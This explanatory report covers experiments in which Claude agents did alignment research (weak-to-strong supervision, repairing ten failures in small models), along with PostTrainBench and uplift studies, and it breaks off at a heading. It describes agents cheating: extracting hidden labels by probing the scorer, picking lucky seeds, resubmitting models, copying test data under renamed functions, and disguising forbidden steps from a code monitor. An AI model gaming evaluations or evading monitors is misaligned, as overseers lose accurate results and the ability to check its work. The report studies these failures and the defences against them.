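The score for this problem is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the same model's accuracy after training on correct labels instead.

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A student at 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 4.6 / 20, or 0.23. A student at 79.4% has recovered 19.4 points and scores 0.97. A student that copies its teacher perfectly scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

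In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three types of task the researchers tested, this was the closest to real alignment training, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Anthropic chose the same type for its agents.

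Jan Leike, a co-author of both papers, had argued in *Alignment is not solved* that PGR makes progress measurable in several areas of alignment research, including weak-to-strong generalisation. In the same post, he acknowledged that Anthropic had worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the experiment, if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents on fuzzy research tasks that people cannot judge reliably. Solving the problem would then be unusually valuable, but only if the methods also worked on tasks very different from the ones used to find them.

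### The set-up

Wen and colleagues used two freely available Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both tiny by current standards. The teacher was better than random guessing but much worse than the student could be. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

The main task was to say which of two chat replies was better. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training data, and others came from different ones. Wen and colleagues set aside two other tasks, judging the correctness of mathematics solutions and of programs, to check the results afterwards.

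The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. To have a method scored, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a remote server, which returned the method's PGR. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and did not limit the number of submissions.

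The researchers also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example received. The directions were deliberately vague, but they helped a lot. A second team of nine, which started without directions, soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, that team reached almost triple the human baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.7. Some of the difference may be luck, since there was only one team in each condition. Still, a milestone based on this experiment would have to state whether the agents received directions.

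More detailed guidance seemed to make the agents perform worse. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, such as proposing ideas, writing a plan and then writing the code, did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. The sequence led them to run full experiments on untested assumptions, while agents without one tended to run a quick check first. Agents also made much less progress with a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance than with vague directions. Wen and colleagues call these findings preliminary because they did not test them at full scale.

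### 0.97 against 0.23

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two authors and the agents worked under different conditions. The authors tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the authors' code for the earlier methods, so their result includes some human work. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, one seventh of the agents' total. Nobody knows how far people would have got with as much time, as many training runs and unlimited use of the scorer.

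The $18,000 also does not include the researchers' work in preparing the problem. They chose a suitable pair of models, assembled the data, searched it for patterns that would reveal the answers, and built the scorer. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success.

Even so, 0.97 is a very large improvement on 0.23, and the work cost little compared with the salaries of the people who would otherwise do it. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. That seems plausible when an attempt takes two hours and a server can grade it immediately, but less so when one experiment takes a month, because trying hundreds of mediocre ideas would then be impractical.

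### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher's labels as evidence about the right answer, and estimates how far to trust each one:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of the two replies is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in the opposite order, and record how strongly the model favours one reply.
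2. For each example, note how confident the teacher was, how strongly the strong model favoured its choice, how much that changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of that kind.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own view, using Bayes' rule, to get a probability that each reply is the better one.
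5. Train the strong model on these probabilities. Then repeat the estimates with the trained model's predictions and train again.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose reply B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, the probability that A is better is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability is about 21%, so the method keeps the teacher's label.

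A human researcher could have done all of this, and Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple. MDL Curriculum, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them at half the learning rate, so that the less reliable labels do not undo what it has learned. One of the four methods that the researchers had tuned by hand also trained on the teacher's confident labels, but without this second stage. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from trying variations that a person would not have got to in a week.

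One of the stranger ideas, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. It selects training examples using the strong model's internal representation of each one. It favours examples whose neighbours in that representation have the same label, and whose label a simple classifier can predict from the representation. It also takes into account how crowded that region is and how uncertain the teacher was, then trains on only the best half of the data.

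EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had tried something similar by hand. Its researchers used the same weak model with a larger student, and dropped the examples whose labels disagreed most with a simple classifier or with their neighbours. This worked less well than ordinary weak-to-strong training, as did most of their other modifications. The two studies used different students and data, so they don't show that the agents were better at developing the idea. EleutherAI also suspected that ordinary training had already brought out nearly everything its student knew about the tasks, which would leave little room for a better method to improve on it. Still, the comparison suggests that reasonable ideas often fail on this problem. Wen and colleagues also report that they had expected many of the directions in which the agents succeeded to fail.

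### Trying the methods elsewhere

The 0.97 was measured on test questions whose labels the agents never had, including some from collections they had not trained on. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever raised the score, so they were optimising against the test. Wen and colleagues accept that it was essentially a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods.

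The mathematics and coding tasks gave a stricter test. The researchers took the two best methods from the chat task and applied them unchanged, except for adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Anthropic reports the results for both:

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on the chat task | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The first method clearly transferred. It scored 0.94 on mathematics, which would be hard to explain if its 0.97 on chat had come mainly from lucky submissions. On coding it scored 0.47, still double the best human-tuned result. With the second method, the student was worse at judging programs than its teacher. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on what the strong model could do before training, and that the model could do much less on coding than on mathematics.

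The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. It improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The paper by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the method tried as the agents' most effective one.

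Wen and colleagues blame the first step of EM Posterior, because the strong model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the invented example, if the strong model had given reply A a 52% chance instead of 70%, the combined probability would have been about 42%, and the teacher's choice would have stood even though the teacher is wrong 40% of the time. They suspect they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because they made it answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. That may be right, but they did not test it. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which they were found.

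One failed trial of one method is weak evidence that nothing would transfer. The failure matters for a milestone mainly because a company could have truthfully announced a result of 0.97 without having a method that improved its own products.

### How the agents cheated

The agents' reward hacks fell into four types.

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, where several language models had written the programs, an agent worked out how to group the programs by model and which groups contained more correct ones.

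Others relied on luck. Training a model involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, so the same method scores slightly differently with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

The third type used the scorer to reveal the labels. If an agent changes its answer to one test question, leaves the others alone and sees the PGR go up, the new answer must be correct. Agents used this method to get the labels for the five questions they were least sure about. On a hypothetical test with 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points, five extra correct answers would raise the PGR by only 0.025. But an agent with unlimited submissions could recover every label this way.

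Finally, some agents avoided the problem entirely. Instead of training a student to judge whether programs were correct, as they were asked to, they wrote tests and ran the programs to find out. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it involves neither a weak teacher nor a strong student, so it doesn't help solve the problem of supervising a stronger model.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The mathematics and coding tasks were the most vulnerable, so the researchers used the chat task for the main experiment.

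Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped against hacks that depend on the scorer only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks. Patching the environment did not solve the problem either, because the agents found new ways round the patches.

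Testing on data from a different source did not reliably expose the shortcuts. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions from outside the training distribution, presumably because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore want future work to test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Choosing the most common answer may work on any collection of mathematics problems, but there is no equivalent trick for comparing two chat replies. They also suggest giving agents several domains to work on from the start, so that a trick specific to one domain raises their score less. In their follow-up that August, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise several benchmarks at once.

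### A milestone stated as a PGR value

A company might adopt the milestone "agents reach a PGR of 0.9 on weak-to-strong supervision". Reaching it honestly would show that the agents could invent training methods, run the experiments and improve on their own results for days with very little direction. An automated alignment researcher would need these research skills.

The PGR would mean little without the models and data behind it. The same method scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.47 on three tasks, so the milestone would have to name the task in advance. The PGR also depends on the ceiling model's score. If the teacher scores 60% and the student 74%, the PGR is 0.70 with a ceiling of 80%, but 0.875 with a ceiling of 76%. A company could therefore raise its PGR, even by accident, by training the ceiling model poorly.

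PGR can also exceed 1, because correct labels don't guarantee the best possible training. In one set of mathematics results in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the teacher scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6%, and the best student reached 21.8%, a PGR of about 1.27. The teacher and the ceiling were only 8.2 points apart, so each percentage point of student accuracy added about 0.12 to PGR. A company should publish the three accuracies along with the ratio, so that readers can see whether a large rise in PGR comes from only one or two points of accuracy.

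Repeating the test on newer agents would have the same memory problem as the reproduction benchmarks, because Anthropic released the code, the data and outlines of several winning methods. A fair repetition would need new data and probably a different pair of models.

A more basic limit is that scoring PGR requires correct labels, which Burns and colleagues note nobody will have for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Developers will have to rely on methods that worked where they could check the answers, and judge whether those methods still work where they can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise an alignment metric while people decide whether the underlying property has improved and whether the result will generalise. A PGR milestone would measure the agents' part of this work, but not whether they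 could take over the people's part, which includes deciding that weak-to-strong supervision was a useful model of the problem.

It also would not distinguish skill at alignment research from general capability. For the agents, this was a machine learning problem in which they had to increase a number, and a model that is better at machine learning will probably increase that number faster, whatever the number measures.

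## An experiment in which agents repaired ten measured alignment failures

The weak-to-strong experiment gave agents one problem and one score to raise. In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader follow-up by Chen and colleagues, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Agents had cheated in April, so the researchers built in several layers of defence against cheating. The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen, though at least one gain was much smaller on those tests.

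### How the agents worked

For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues chose a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed earlier research on the problem. Then five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
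2. Write a short paper describing the method, and submit the code to a monitor for approval.
3. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and post the scores where the other agents can see them.

The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods in total, and nine of the teams proposed more than 120 each. Most methods were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper.

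The winning method for deception is an example of what the agents added. The model normally answered that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it would write Sydney if a user applied pressure or supplied a passage containing the false claim. The method trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. On its own, this might have taught the model to contradict anything a user added, so the training data included pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so a model that contradicted everything would fail on one example in each pair.

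### Headroom closed

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the headroom it closed, meaning the share of the distance from the model's starting score to a perfect score:

headroom closed = (score after training − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. The measure resembles PGR, except that the top of the scale is a perfect score instead of the strong model's ceiling. The starting score strongly affects the result, since a gain of 0.1 closes 25% of the headroom for a model that starts at 0.6 and 50% for one that starts at 0.8.

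Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed on them. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three values multiplied together. A method that closes 0.5 of the headroom on two benchmarks but leaves the third unchanged therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 0.33.

A low result on one benchmark sharply lowers the overall score. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored 26% overall, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

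| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
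| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The ranking does not show that reward hacking is generally easier to fix than sycophancy. Both rows use the same 2-billion-parameter model but different benchmarks, and most of the other rows use different models as well. A company that adopted "agents close 50% of the headroom" as a milestone could already claim it for six of the ten failures, and could claim a seventh by choosing easier benchmarks.

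### What each defence blocks

In April, agents recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In August, they had to submit a trained model instead of predictions. The evaluator ran the model on questions the agents never saw and returned only total scores for each benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden for each failure, to catch tricks that worked only on the scored benchmarks. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour in different material. For hallucination, for example, the agents trained against benchmarks of grounded answers, and the hidden benchmark tested whether the model could check summaries for consistency. The agents had no permission to read the hidden data, which belonged to a separate user account on the computer.

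Using several benchmarks at once mattered. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one scored benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the headroom there, but only 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. The method also closed 69% on the hidden benchmark, so it would have passed a check on that benchmark alone despite failing on two other tests of the same behaviour. Similarly, three teams working on jailbreaks with one benchmark each all raised their own score, but their winning methods made almost no average difference on the benchmarks those teams had not used.

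The capability check is meant to catch methods that make a model safer by making it worse at everything. After each training run, the evaluator tested the model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. It rejected any method that caused a significant drop in any of the three.

The code monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read each program before it ran. It blocked programs that used benchmark data or that trained the small model on text from Claude or any other larger model. Without the ban on such text, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude, a method that works only when a better-aligned model is available to copy.

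The agent also had to finish its short paper before training and could not change it afterwards, which stopped it from inventing an explanation to fit the result. A second monitor compared the paper with the code so that a human reader could rely on the paper's description. Neither measure prevented the agent from trying many methods and reporting the best.

The last safeguard was Petri, an automated auditing tool that invents new situations and talks to the model for up to five turns. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the method they chose. They did not use Petri to choose anything in the main experiment, so its results are the strongest evidence from the three safeguards. However, Petri's auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic models carried out, approved and graded the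 research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that systems with shared weights and training are likely to make correlated mistakes, and the same concern applies to closely related models.

### Did the improvements carry over?

On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model's score for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on, and the gains persisted. In tests with Petri, the trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

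"Better than the untrained model" is a low bar, and the size of the gain varied. Petri scores a model from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. For two failures, the figures allow a direct comparison with the benchmarks:

| Failure | Headroom closed on benchmarks | Petri score before and after | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 to 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 to 5.7 | 28% |

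The two methods look about equally successful on the benchmarks, but only one came close to fixing the behaviour under audit. Petri is a severe test because its judge scores the worst moment in a conversation, but a reader who saw only the 82% would probably still expect a much more honest model.

The audit also found that the last part of the search achieved little. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 under Petri, slightly better than the winner, though the difference was within the margin of error. On prompt injection, 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures. They offer several explanations, including that the benchmarks can induce only a limited amount of general improvement and that small models may have little room left to improve.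 The practical conclusion for milestones, which is compatible with all of these explanations, is that a rise in headroom closed from 60% to 80% may bring no visible improvement in behaviour.

In one case a higher benchmark score came with worse behaviour. The researchers had another team of agents work on sycophancy and accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The best result rose from 23% to 34% of headroom closed, but when tested with Petri, the resulting model did worse than the one from the ordinary run and barely better than the untrained model.

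### A capability check that allows large drops

The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, although Anthropic describes the agents' methods as preserving general capability. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of the methods, including those for deception and jailbreaks. Knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but the reward-hacking method lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points.

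All ten passed because the check rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original's. The instruction-following test has 200 questions, which makes these intervals wide. If the original model gets 80% right, its interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the trained model gets 69%, its interval runs from about 62.6% to 75.4%, which overlaps the original's, so a drop of 11 points passes. Chen and colleagues estimate that the smallest drop the check can detect is roughly 11 to 13 points, and acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

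Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten are. If the true effect were zero, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. Some of the ten share an original model, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern still points to a real decline.

The drawback may also result from the search. An agent that tries 150 methods and keeps the best one that passes will tend to choose one close to the limit of what the check allows. Bowkis and colleagues argue similarly that, under human review, optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those the reviewer is least likely to catch.

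The same thing happened in two longer runs with a different check. For each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures together. In these runs the agents optimised the Petri score directly. A model can look safe by refusing most requests, so the researchers rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model.

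On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted submission scored 21.6% on a version of headroom closed adapted to ten failures, while the best rejected one scored 48.0%. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the refusal check. The winner barely passed it, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. The winner on the larger model passed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10.

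These checks were still useful, because without them the agents would have delivered models that refused far more. But a company that reports a safety gain "with no significant loss of capability" should give the size of the loss and the smallest loss its test could have detected. Using four times as many questions would halve the width of the intervals. Comparing the two models question by question would also help, since both answer the same ones.

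### The methods flagged as cheating

After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed what the monitor flagged and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted a model of unchanged quality, hoping that random variation would produce a higher score. In ten cases it had built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden step from the monitor that approves code. Some cases fell into more than one category.

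None of the 39 became a reported result. Only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The defences therefore seem to have worked against these agents, which is a clear improvement on April.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor could recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning, but says future models may not. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Counted by team instead, the 39 cases come to about four for each team of five agents over a run of at most two days.

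### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline consists of 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers covered seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the results.

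The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agent teams took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human idea. Each team had five agents, each using about $4 an hour in model use, so this cost roughly $130, not counting the graphics processors. The researchers cost $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost $1,200.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives 85% of the deception headroom for the agents, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and 20% for people, averaged over all six human ideas. It also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea at about 68%. On jailbreaks, the lead over the best human idea was much larger, at 67% to 10%.

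The human researchers also never saw results, because they wrote proposals that other people ran. An agent could try something, see which benchmark had not changed, and adjust. This may explain much of the gap on deception, where the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core. Both used the model's own honest answers to train it to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. They differed in their refinements, which repeated testing helps a researcher find. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, but see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

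### How the best of 150 attempts inflates a score

The agents' result was the highest of about 150 measured scores, while people had one to seven ideas for each failure. Picking the best of so many scores would favour the agents even if their methods were no better.

Every score includes some luck, such as which test questions happened to suit the model. If someone draws 150 numbers from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest will be about 2.6 on average.

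Suppose that every human and agent method really closes 50% of the headroom, and that luck gives a single measurement a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 150 agent methods will score about 50 + 2.6 × 4, or a little over 60%. The best of four human ideas will score about 54%, or about 52% if averaging over three training runs removes as much of the luck as it can. In the averaged case, the agents appear to win by eight points even though all the methods are equally good.

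Luck on this scale could account for a good part of a lead of 82% to 68%, but it cannot explain a lead of 67% to 10%. The researchers acknowledge the bias. The usual remedy is to score the winner again on fresh questions with new random seeds and report only the second score. The bias affects the hidden benchmark results less, because the researchers did not use those scores to select the top method.

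The most common form of cheating in the experiment deliberately exploited the same effect, in which any search over noisy scores unintentionally favors results that are high by chance. For example, an agent could resubmit a model ten times and keep the highest score.

A whole run can also score well by luck. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with different parts of the set-up removed, and the best scores ranged from 17% to 29%. They concluded that these differences were smaller than the variation they saw when they repeated a run unchanged. A milestone that depends on a single run could therefore be met or missed by chance.

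### Did human ideas help the agents?

The researchers also tested whether agents did better when they started from human ideas. Thirty runs that each began with one human proposal did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea made no difference either. The ideas widened the search at first, but the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts.

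The August result is better evidence than the April one, in which vague starting directions seemed to help, because it comes from many more runs. The August agents also began with a survey of published methods, which may have given them most of what a researcher would have suggested. People defined the failure and chose the benchmarks for both groups, so the result does not show that the agents could have worked without any human direction.

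### Training a stronger model

To align their successors, AI agents need to be able to work on models at least as capable as themselves. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce the ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process.

The agent could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score under Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data.

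This is a much better result than the April trial on a production model, which produced no measurable improvement. The procedure was also more realistic, since the agent worked directly on the model it was supposed to improve.

The comparison with 72% is less impressive than it looks. The agent was optimising the audit score that the researchers used to judge it, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been for the small models. Anthropic's full training also has to address much more than these ten failures. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterwards.

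The two models also differed only slightly in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The trial therefore provides little evidence about models with a much larger gap between them.

Anthropic says in its summary that the winning solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The paper instead compares the solution with the alignment stages of two published open models, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Both figures compare a dataset for ten measured behaviours with training meant to shape a model's behaviour in general, so a developer could not replace that training with the dataset and expect the same model.

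### PostTrainBench

Anthropic has released its code and benchmarks, so other groups can repeat the experiment. A limited search found no replication or detailed critique. The closest comparable work, from a group based mainly in Tübingen, concerns capability rather than alignment. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant.

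An agent receives one of four small raw models, one of seven benchmarks, a graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It has to find or create its own training data and choose its own methods. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. The final score is a weighted average over all 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and it is compared with the score of the assistants that the models' developers released.

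*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives more recent scores, including one for its own system, in which several agents plan from a library of over 300 papers and change one part of the training at a time. The last column in the table shows each score as a share of the gap between the raw models and the official assistants.

| System | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
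| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official assistants | 51.1 | 100% |

Scores have risen quickly since March, but the early gains were easier. Raw models often fail because they put their answers in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 mainly by correcting this. Going much further should require better training methods. The newest systems have passed 30, so further gains should be more informative. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding scaffold and 39.0 in TrainExplorer, so scaffolding still matters a lot.

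Agents can already beat the official models on a narrow target. TrainExplorer averaged 92% on using software tools, compared with 85% for the official models. But the agents trained a separate model for each benchmark, while the developers had to make one general-purpose model. The ten alignment repairs have the same limitation, because in the main experiment each team fixed one failure and did not have to check whether its method made the other nine worse.

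PostTrainBench had fewer defences against cheating. Test questions were available online, and the rules forbade agents to train on them but did not prevent it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations flagged in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train the base model it had been given and submitted the official instruction-tuned version instead.

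Twelve flags in 84 runs is about 14%, far above the 2.4% in Anthropic's experiment, but the rates are not directly comparable because a PostTrainBench run lasts up to ten hours and can include many attempts, while Anthropic counted each attempt separately. The models and monitors also differed. Rank and colleagues found that the strongest agent broke the rules most often, so a developer cannot assume that the cheating rate will fall as agents improve.

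Other groups now build systems specifically to do well on this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several, and also generates many similar tasks from which a model can learn the skill itself. The same approach would work for alignment benchmarks, but a higher score would then be weaker evidence of other research skills, as with agents trained to reproduce papers.

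## How much AI speeds up human researchers: trials and surveys

In the experiments so far, agents worked alone on problems that people had chosen and prepared. In everyday research, a person often hands an agent part of a job, checks the result and does the rest. A company might therefore set a milestone for people and AI together, such as "AI makes our alignment researchers twice as productive". Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's speed or output. Two sound studies can measure very different uplifts for the same person, because "productive" can refer to speed, output or the value of the output.

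### Speed, output and value

The evaluator METR (2026) illustrates the difference with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, but now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

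The number of pull requests has doubled. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33 on the old tasks. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed uplift of 1.5 on the new tasks. The uplift in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. METR supposes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so extra pull requests only partly make up for a shortage of documents. On that assumption, value rises by a factor of 1.41.

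METR's other example has a larger change, in which a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Speed on the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of the work | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed on the new tasks | 1.5 | 3.0 |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the uplift in value always lies between the two speed figures if people divide their time as well as possible and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The range widens as AI improves, and the upper figure can become almost meaningless. One author started building personal apps once an AI agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes, an enormous speed-up. But the author had built almost no apps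 before, which suggests that they were never worth much. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

Randomised trials mostly measure speed, and company records mostly count output. A milestone for alignment research should ideally be based on value, which is harder to measure than either.

### The trial that found a slowdown

The best-known measurement of uplift is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to determine whether AI was allowed on each task.

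The developers in this trial defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, code submissions or pull requests, but AI can raise such counts by writing longer code or by leading people to split one job into several.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

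These results do not show that AI slows developers down today. The participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half had never used the code editor provided. AI also had less room to help because they knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large, with strict standards. Even for early 2025, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The more durable finding is that experienced developers, judging tasks they had just finished, misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

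### Why the second trial could not measure the change

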